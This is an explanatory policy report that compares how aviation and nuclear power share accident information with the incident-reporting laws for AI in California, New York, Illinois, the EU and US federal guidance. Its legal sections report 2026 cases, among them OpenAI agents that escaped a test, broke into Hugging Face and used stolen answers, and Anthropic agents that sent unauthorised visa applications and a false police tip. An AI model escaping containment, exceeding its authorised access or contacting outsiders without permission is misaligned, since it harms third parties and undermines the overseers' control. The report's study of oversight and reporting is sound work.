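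Public rankings seem to have some effect. In the 2025 index, the average score rose by almost ten points after companies saw their initial scores and responded, often by clarifying or adding to their disclosures. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

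Customers also reward only part of the value of disclosure. They might pay more for a product from a company that is honest about its faults, but they have little reason to pay for lessons that make a competitor's product safer. In the worked example, the company would disclose only if b rose from 2 to more than 10, however much the other five developers stood to gain. Customers also can't reward honesty accurately if they can't tell a company that stays silent about its incidents from a safe one.

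A company that expects a poor grade can also decline to cooperate. Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies. Ten of them, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, did not take part and received no score. xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's earlier surveys but not the one in 2026.

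## How aviation and nuclear power came to share accident information

Airlines and nuclear operators have many of the same reasons as AI companies to keep quiet, including lawsuits, embarrassment and trouble with regulators. Both industries still built systems for sharing what goes wrong, mostly after accidents in which somebody had already seen the danger but the warning had not reached the people who needed it.

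### The warning that stayed at United Airlines

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. When the plane was 44 miles out, a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain concluded he could go straight down to 1,800 feet. The overhead view on his chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for part of the route ahead. He noticed this on the way down but decided it did not apply to him. The chart's side view covered only the last few miles, where 1,800 feet was safe. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

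The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes, found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. That crew landed safely and reported the event to United, which had started a programme in January 1974 that let pilots report anonymously and promised not to punish them. United asked several other pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. It then sent its own crews a notice that the words "cleared for approach" "generally put the flightcrew on their own", but TWA's pilots did not get the notice.

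United did contact the control tower at Dulles, which belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. United's representative believed afterwards that controllers would give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) therefore describes the FAA as notified, while FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* records that United saw no need to contact the agency. Both accounts can be correct if the news never went beyond the tower. It had little effect even at the tower, since TWA 514 got its clearance 14 miles earlier than United expected.

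FAA headquarters had received earlier warnings. The US Air Force had questioned the rules on approach clearances in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA that the ambiguity could end in disaster. That December, the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misunderstandings, and it cancelled the notice the following June. At the hearing on the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not been aware of any potential for confusion. The NTSB listed the agency's failure to act as a contributing factor.

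The FAA now accepts that the crash might not have happened if United's findings had been shared more widely. That seems right, because the captain had seen the correct altitude but persuaded himself to disregard it, and United's notice dealt with that error. But the FAA had known about the underlying problem for seven years, so a better way of collecting warnings would have been only part of the remedy.

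### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Witnesses at the hearing also explained that few warnings reached the FAA because pilots and controllers feared punishment. In the spring of 1975 the FAA invited them to report hazards in confidence, but the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences. It soon concluded that people would speak more freely to another agency, so it turned to NASA, the space agency, which does aviation research but does not enforce flying rules. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. NASA runs it, and the FAA pays for it and grants immunity to people who report.

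Anyone can file a report, and it can describe a hazard as well as an event. Most reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) reprinted one from a private pilot who had strayed into restricted airspace at Monterey, California, for about a minute. He blamed his loss of awareness, his choice of route and poor radio reception, and suggested a new radio relay on a nearby ridge. A pilot who expected a fine would have had good reason to leave out his own part in the incident.

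According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event, choose some for closer study, and may call the reporter with questions. NASA date-stamps the strip at the top of the form, which has the reporter's name and contact details, and returns it as proof of filing without keeping a copy. Staff then remove any other details that could identify people, add the report to a public database if they have studied it closely, and destroy the original.

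Reports of crimes and accidents do not get this protection. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. The FAA may not ask for any other report or use one to punish anyone. As of 2021, nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

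The FAA can still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller. It may then formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
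- The pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it.

The pilot therefore benefits from reporting a violation even if the FAA already knows about it, unless the violation was deliberate. The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed the report.

When a report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert with names removed to whoever has the authority to fix it. NASA issues alert bulletins for urgent hazards and "For Your Information" notices for others, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather.

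But NASA cannot order anyone to act. Its August 2026 newsletter included a controller's plea about an approach to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, where small planes not in contact with controllers can cross the path of arriving jets. The controller wrote that "controllers have been screaming about this for years."

The number of reports has grown about thirtyfold since the system began.

| Period | Reports per month |
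|---|---|
| First years | About 400 |
| March 1996 | 2,568 |
| 2019 (average) | 8,990 |
| 2020 (average) | 5,471 |
| 2023 (average) | 8,841 |
| June 2026 | 11,992 |

Almost half of the reports in June 2026 came from airline and air taxi pilots. The number of reports depends heavily on the amount of flying, and it dropped in 2020 when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. It also depends on how willing people are to report, so it is a poor measure of danger.

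By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In the first 20 years it issued about one alert for every 135 reports, and since then about one for every 350. Perhaps fewer hazards now need an alert, or more people report small mistakes to get the waiver.

### A separate investigator for crashes

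The ASRS handles events that stop short of an accident. The NTSB investigates accidents and does not rely on volunteered information. For TWA 514, it had the wreckage, the flight data recorder, the cockpit voice recorder and sworn testimony from a public hearing. It could match the captain's words to the plane's altitude at each moment.

The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It can't fine anyone or write rules; those powers remain with the Federal Aviation Administration. US law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although claimants can use the facts its investigators gather. This reduces one of the legal risks that make companies reluctant to explain their failures.

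Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, in 1975. In its TWA report, the board blamed the crew's decision to descend, but it traced that decision to unclear air traffic procedures, criticised the FAA for ignoring years of complaints, and sent the agency 14 recommendations. The FAA would have found it harder to reach those conclusions if it had been investigating its own procedures.

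Afterwards, the FAA required controllers to include altitude limits in such clearances, added an altitude alarm to their radar, and ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry had a near miss like United's on 24 September 1977, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor system. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam but stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, recalls the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

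The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. The instruments showed the water level in that tank rising while the reactor as a whole was losing water. This misled the operators, who had learned to avoid overfilling the tank, and they cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes the crew worked out what was wrong and closed a backup valve before the reactor suffered serious damage.

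On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, but it was running near full power. The operators made the same mistake with the emergency cooling, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident badly damaged public confidence in nuclear power.

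President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the events at Davis-Besse had foreshadowed the accident. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had written a memo about the operators' mistake at Davis-Besse. He warned that it could cause a very serious accident under other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but the company sent no new instructions.

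United at least warned its own pilots, whereas Babcock & Wilcox failed to warn its customers, who had no reason to think that a valve problem in Ohio concerned them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also disregarded warnings. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island described a serious lack of communication "within and among" the companies involved, and found a similar problem inside the NRC.

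### Inspection by other operators

The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. INPO collects reports of events from every US nuclear plant, picks out the important ones and sends the lessons to the other plants. Unlike the ASRS, INPO also sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes staff from other utilities, watches people work and rates the plant.

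The ratings are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a utility money and damages its prestige. The utilities own the insurer, so each also helps pay for damage at the others' plants.

INPO was effective partly because the NRC had the power to close plants. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company that ran the plant a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, doubted that pressure from other companies would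 have been enough without a regulator that could close a plant.

The public can read the event reports that reactor operators must file with the NRC, but can't see INPO's ratings, which show whether other nuclear professionals consider a plant badly run. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep secret some reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The argument for secrecy is that plant staff would otherwise hide problems from the inspectors, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are any good.

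The damage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant gave reason to doubt that sharing information was enough to prevent accidents. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the high-pressure water. INPO had inspected the plant regularly. French operators had found the same kind of cracks that caused the leak in their own reactors in 1991, and the US industry knew about them, but the plant's managers put off a proper inspection.

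Bommasani and colleagues drew a related lesson from the energy industry, that California should use companies' expertise but have someone independent verify their safety claims. INPO supplies the expertise, and the NRC, which has its own inspectors at every US plant, does much of the verification.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn other countries

Soviet nuclear secrecy extended well beyond weapons and kept Chernobyl's operators from learning about faults in their own type of reactor. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had an accident that damaged its fuel and showed how unstable the design could be at low power. In 1983 engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, discovered that the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power when they all dropped in together to shut it down.

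The designers told other plants that they would restrict how the control rods could be used, according to a 1992 International Atomic Energy Agency review. They never imposed the restrictions, and the operators did not understand the danger. On 26 April 1986, during a test at Chernobyl, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button while the reactor was unstable and almost all its control rods were withdrawn. Power surged and the reactor exploded.

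The Soviet government also failed to tell its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms and at first suspected their own reactor. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, more than two days after the explosion.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect in October. When an accident could send a significant amount of radiation across its borders, a country must notify the states that may be affected, either itself or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and then keep those states informed. The country where the accident happened judges whether the release is significant. The convention also barely covers near misses, so it would not have required the Soviet Union to report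 the discovery at Ignalina.

Nuclear operators filled part of that gap themselves. In 1989 they met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which extended INPO's practice of sharing event reports and inspecting plants confidentially to the rest of the world. Soviet and Western operators were soon visiting each other's plants. Membership did not guarantee safety. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami caused three of its reactors at Fukushima to melt down in 2011.

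### Whether sharing made the industries safer

Both industries became much safer. Pilots used to fly a working plane into the ground, as TWA 514's did, on about one in every three million flights. The FAA puts the rate now at less than one in 20 million. US nuclear plants ran at an average of 56% of their capacity in 1980 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. In 1980 a typical US reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times for every 7,000 hours of operation, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once.

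It is much harder to say how much of this came from sharing information. The FAA attributes the fall in ground collisions largely to the warning devices that airlines began installing around the time the ASRS opened. Controllers' procedures, charts and radar also changed in those years. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, also credits the warning devices and better communication with controllers for the decline in US air disasters. Since every airline got the ASRS along with these other improvements, nobody can compare airlines that had it with similar ones that did not.

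The nuclear figures have the same problem. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better training, clearer control rooms and more inspections. Some of the worst plants closed, and others changed hands when states opened their electricity markets to competition. The new owners had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running. Davis-Besse also showed in 2002 that a reactor can run with few stops and still be unsafe.

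Reporting and equipment also overlap as causes, because reports help people decide what to fix. NASA traces several reforms partly to ASRS reports, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable". The better evidence comes from particular cases in which a report led to an alert and then to a repair. A few such cases are not enough to estimate lives saved, but they show that the system finds faults that people can fix.

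Nobody knows how many events go unreported. NASA does not check whether the reports it receives are accurate, as its *ASRS Database Online* explains, and the people who choose to report are not a random sample. The database is therefore useful for finding out what can go wrong, but a poor basis for estimating how often it does. A falling count can also be misleading. According to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), a separate reporting programme for charter airlines received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The foundation that runs it gave several possible explanations, including better weather and safer flying, but acknowledged that people might have been reporting less.

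Even a large number of reports does no good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times since late 2021. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

### How well the model fits AI

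Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, treats US systems for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research as templates for AI. Ortega argues that accidents or misuse in any of these fields could kill thousands of people within months. Under the proposal, a developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would investigate, and could then order every relevant developer to correct the same weakness. NASA cannot issue such orders, though that power might have been useful at Teterboro.

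However, a similar worst case does not mean that the same institutions would work. United's near miss was valuable mainly because other airlines flew the same approach, not because of how many people might have died. Ortega's proposal also covers only systems that companies have released to the public, so it would have missed the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test at OpenAI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, changes faster and is harder to detect, and that experts disagree more about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if AI policy cannot copy nuclear policy, because we can also learn from working out why an approach would fail.

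The confidentiality of the ASRS would be hard to copy for AI. The system receives about 12,000 reports a month, so a pilot's report without a name could have come from almost anyone. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and readers could probably guess which of them had written an anonymous report about an agent breaking out of a test. The waiver would also be hard to copy, because it protects pilots from losing their licence and AI engineers do not need one. Engineers may also be more afraid of their employer than of the government.

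A small number of companies is less of a problem for inspections like INPO's. It could even help, because a few chief executives can easily compare themselves with one another. But the US utilities of 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so one could show another how it ran its plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers into their research systems. They would more easily accept inspectors from independent testing organisations.

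Rees called the utilities "hostages of each other" because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Airlines have a milder form of the same problem. AI developers may not feel it as strongly. The incidents of 2026 brought warnings from the White House, but a company may also hope to win customers who lose trust in a rival. If so, developers would need a shared insurer, or a regulator as powerful as the NRC, to have the same interest in one another's safety as utilities have.

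AI companies would also find it harder to agree on what to report. TWA 514 was below the 3,400-foot minimum shown on the chart for that area, and anyone with the flight data could confirm it. AI incidents have no agreed definition. An agent that finds an unexpected way to finish its task may be doing its job well or exceeding its instructions, depending on how those instructions are interpreted. Models also change within months, while a reactor runs for decades, so a lesson about one model's behaviour may soon be out of date. Lessons about how companies test and monitor their models should last longer, and they can apply to rivals, as OpenAI's did to Anthropic.

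Some AI lessons are also more sensitive. An account of how an agent got past a company's defences may help attackers and show rivals what the model can do, whereas an account of how a pilot misread a chart doesn't help anyone build a better aircraft. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding that points to a similar difficulty in nuclear safety cooperation between countries. The more complex a safety technology is, the more the two sides must reveal to share it, and the more they need to trust each other. AI companies could still copy the ASRS practice of separating the alert from the full report, so that other developers learn which weakness to look for without learning everything about how the agent exploited it.

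AI has one advantage over aviation, which is that developers can record almost everything their agents do, whereas the ASRS depends on people admitting to mistakes that often nobody else saw. Anthropic could therefore search old transcripts for incidents that its staff had missed. For AI, a duty to search the records regularly might do more good than a confidential form. Somebody would still have to act on what the search finds, which is the other half of the lesson from Babcock & Wilcox. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and staff let the test continue.

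The NTSB is probably the easiest of these institutions to adapt, because it does not need thousands of reports or trust between competitors. An airline cannot choose who investigates its crashes, but OpenAI chose which outsiders would examine its models after the Hugging Face breach. An AI investigator would need staff who understand the models and legal power to obtain logs before a company deletes them. It should be separate from the government bodies that test AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could not have judged neutrally what went wrong in its own test of Claude Mythos 5.

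## What AI developers must report, and when

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require some AI developers to report safety incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. The EU's reporting duty has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. The US federal government has no such general law, but in October 2026 it published voluntary practices and began designing a reporting process.

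The state laws would probably have covered few or none of the incidents that became public in 2026, because they mostly require a report only after a death or injury.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Such a company must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of these events:

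- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The event does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

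A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

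These definitions leave gaps. If spies copied the weights of a company's best model, the theft would not be a critical safety incident until somebody got hurt. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider version of the same category, which also counts damage to property.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office of Emergency Services needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may send more information later.

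California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a failure to report, but only from "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

The law covers models that a company never releases. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The state could learn of a danger this way before anything goes wrong, although it would be relying on the company's own assessment.

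### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines a critical safety incident in the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The biggest difference is the 72-hour reporting deadline, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

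The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which predates the final amendment, lists several other differences. The RAISE Act exempts universities and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. Its 72-hour deadline also used a "reasonable belief" standard, so a company could not delay its report until it was certain what had happened.

New York's three-day deadline is demanding by the standards of 2026. After finding its stray visa applications and false police tip, Anthropic took between one and two and a half weeks to notify those affected. Neither event resembles a critical safety incident, but a company that took that long to report one would miss New York's deadline and might miss California's.

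Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other US jurisdiction requires this, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Most of the delay in disclosing incidents in 2026 came before companies discovered them, so an auditor who checks how a company searches its records could speed up disclosure more than a short deadline would.

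### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena compared the event with the definition that all three states share. Nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was limited. That rules out every category except the one about deception, which has several conditions.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents bypassed the restrictions on them and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. This might count as deception, or the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Deception is also hard to define for an AI agent, especially if it depends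 on the agent's intentions.

The event must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out hacking tasks in a controlled environment, and it does not seem to have planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the breach arguably meets this condition. A test of hacking ability is not obviously a test of deception, though OpenAI could reply that it had switched off safeguards to see what the models would do.

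The last condition is that the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, because they see a break-in with limited damage as far from an event that kills dozens of people. A counterargument is that the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the law does not specify how strongly an incident must point towards harm on that scale, or what level of risk to compare it with.

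A company has to report only if all three conditions hold, so the definition is narrower than any one condition suggests. Suppose a lawyer thinks each condition is 60% likely to hold, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is then only about 22%. More information might settle whether they do, but Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to produce that information. A law should therefore not require a company to have it before reporting.

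GovAI noted in September that California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considered the gap a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

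The reporting threshold may be hard to change without new legislation. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that New York's new office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act. The office may therefore be able to clarify what companies must report, but it cannot rewrite the statute.

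### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A model is presumed to have such risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A serious incident under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

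- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A signatory must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

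The code also requires much more information than California does. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must also analyse the root cause, update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The possible fines are also much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

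In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but warn that future incidents may fall outside the Act. OpenAI notified the AI Office. The company had traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July, so the code's five-day reporting limit would have expired on 25 July.

The EU might never hear about some incidents, because the Act's definition depends on harm that has already happened. A company that stops an escaping agent before it does harm may have nothing to report. Anthropic's visa applications also seem to fall outside the definition, since they did no known damage. GovAI identifies two further weaknesses in the EU's rules, which do not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the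 industry.

The table compares the four sets of rules. A dash marks a missing entry. New York's penalty figures come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for urgent cases | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
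| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Little more than the date and a summary | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | — | — | Little more than the date and a summary | — |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Harm, chain of events, model, response and root cause, with regular updates | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

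### The federal practices and reporting channel

The federal government's voluntary practices of 16 October 2026 set a much lower threshold. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an "SI control incident" requires only significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. It does not require proof that the agent was deceptive, hurt anyone, or made a catastrophe more likely.

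The Hugging Face breach would therefore qualify easily. Incidents that don't involve hacking might also qualify, since the agencies' examples include agents that operate physical equipment without permission, contact outsiders, or make unauthorised financial transactions. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was an unauthorised contact with an outsider, but it is less clear whether the agencies would consider it significant.

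Besides the three steps for reporting to affected parties, the government and the public, the agencies recommend some preparation that also makes reporting easier. They advise companies to decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, to rehearse their response, and to set up a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has affected them. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face, although it did not know at first which company to contact.

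Hoefer notes that the practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report, and create channels for sending the three agencies information about incidents and near misses. None of the state laws requires this much, but a company can ignore the practices without penalty. The agencies have also deferred some work, including a common system for scoring severity.

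A separate federal channel is supposed to be stricter, since the White House's Super Intelligence Force wants developers to disclose incidents immediately. The task force is also interested in a wider range of events than the three agencies are, including hacks and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, is designing the channel. In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building the federal reporting system.

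The word "immediately" will need a definition. It could mean when an alert goes off, when staff confirm what happened, or when the company knows whom it has affected. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's first alert and its discovery of the victim were a day apart, but in other cases the gap could be weeks. The consequences for a company that did not comply are also uncertain, since no federal law clearly requires such reports.

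Some AI incidents fall under older federal rules that weren't written with AI in mind. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists several. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Anthropic will come under this rule if it completes the share offering it filed for in October. But the rule mainly covers attacks on a company's own systems and data, so a developer might not have to disclose that its agent broke into someone else's.

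All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. None of these rules clearly applies when a developer sees alarming behaviour in a test and no outsider is affected.

### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would create federal duties for AI developers. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if nobody had been injured. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies were taking precautions. That power is closer to inspection than to a reporting duty.

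The draft Great American AI Act would stay closer to the state laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection closely track those of California, New York and Illinois, with some adjustments. Copying the states would make the rules more uniform, but if the draft kept their definition of an incident, the gaps in that definition would apply nationwide. Congress would have to decide how far a federal law should override state rules.

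Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by the end of November 2026. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

Federal rules could also take effect through the states. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal document must have reporting standards at least roughly as strict as California's and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then has to report to California only if that standard requires it.

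If the company then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that chose this route. New York's office will also be able to approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk. California has reason to be careful about accepting a federal channel that keeps reports secret from the states, because it could lose the information that SB 53 exists to collect.

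### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for the US state laws and the EU regime:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify which agent was responsible for an action.
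5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbour arrangements, to encourage companies to report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The incidents of 2026 support most of this list. Better identification of agents would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know whose agent had attacked it, and the Philadelphia police, who did not know that a machine had written to them. Anthropic could search for old incidents only because it had kept its transcripts. SB 53 requires developers who redact a published document to keep the full version for five years, but it sets no such period for incident records.

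The proposal on internal use is already partly law in California, since SB 53 applies to unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach was not reportable because it did not meet the law's requirement of harm or deception. Independent investigation would be a bigger change. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs or question staff.

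These recommendations would still leave out many AI systems. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that independent incident reporting is urgently needed for open models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to another. The developer of such a model may never learn how people are using it.

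California encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but does not require it. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.
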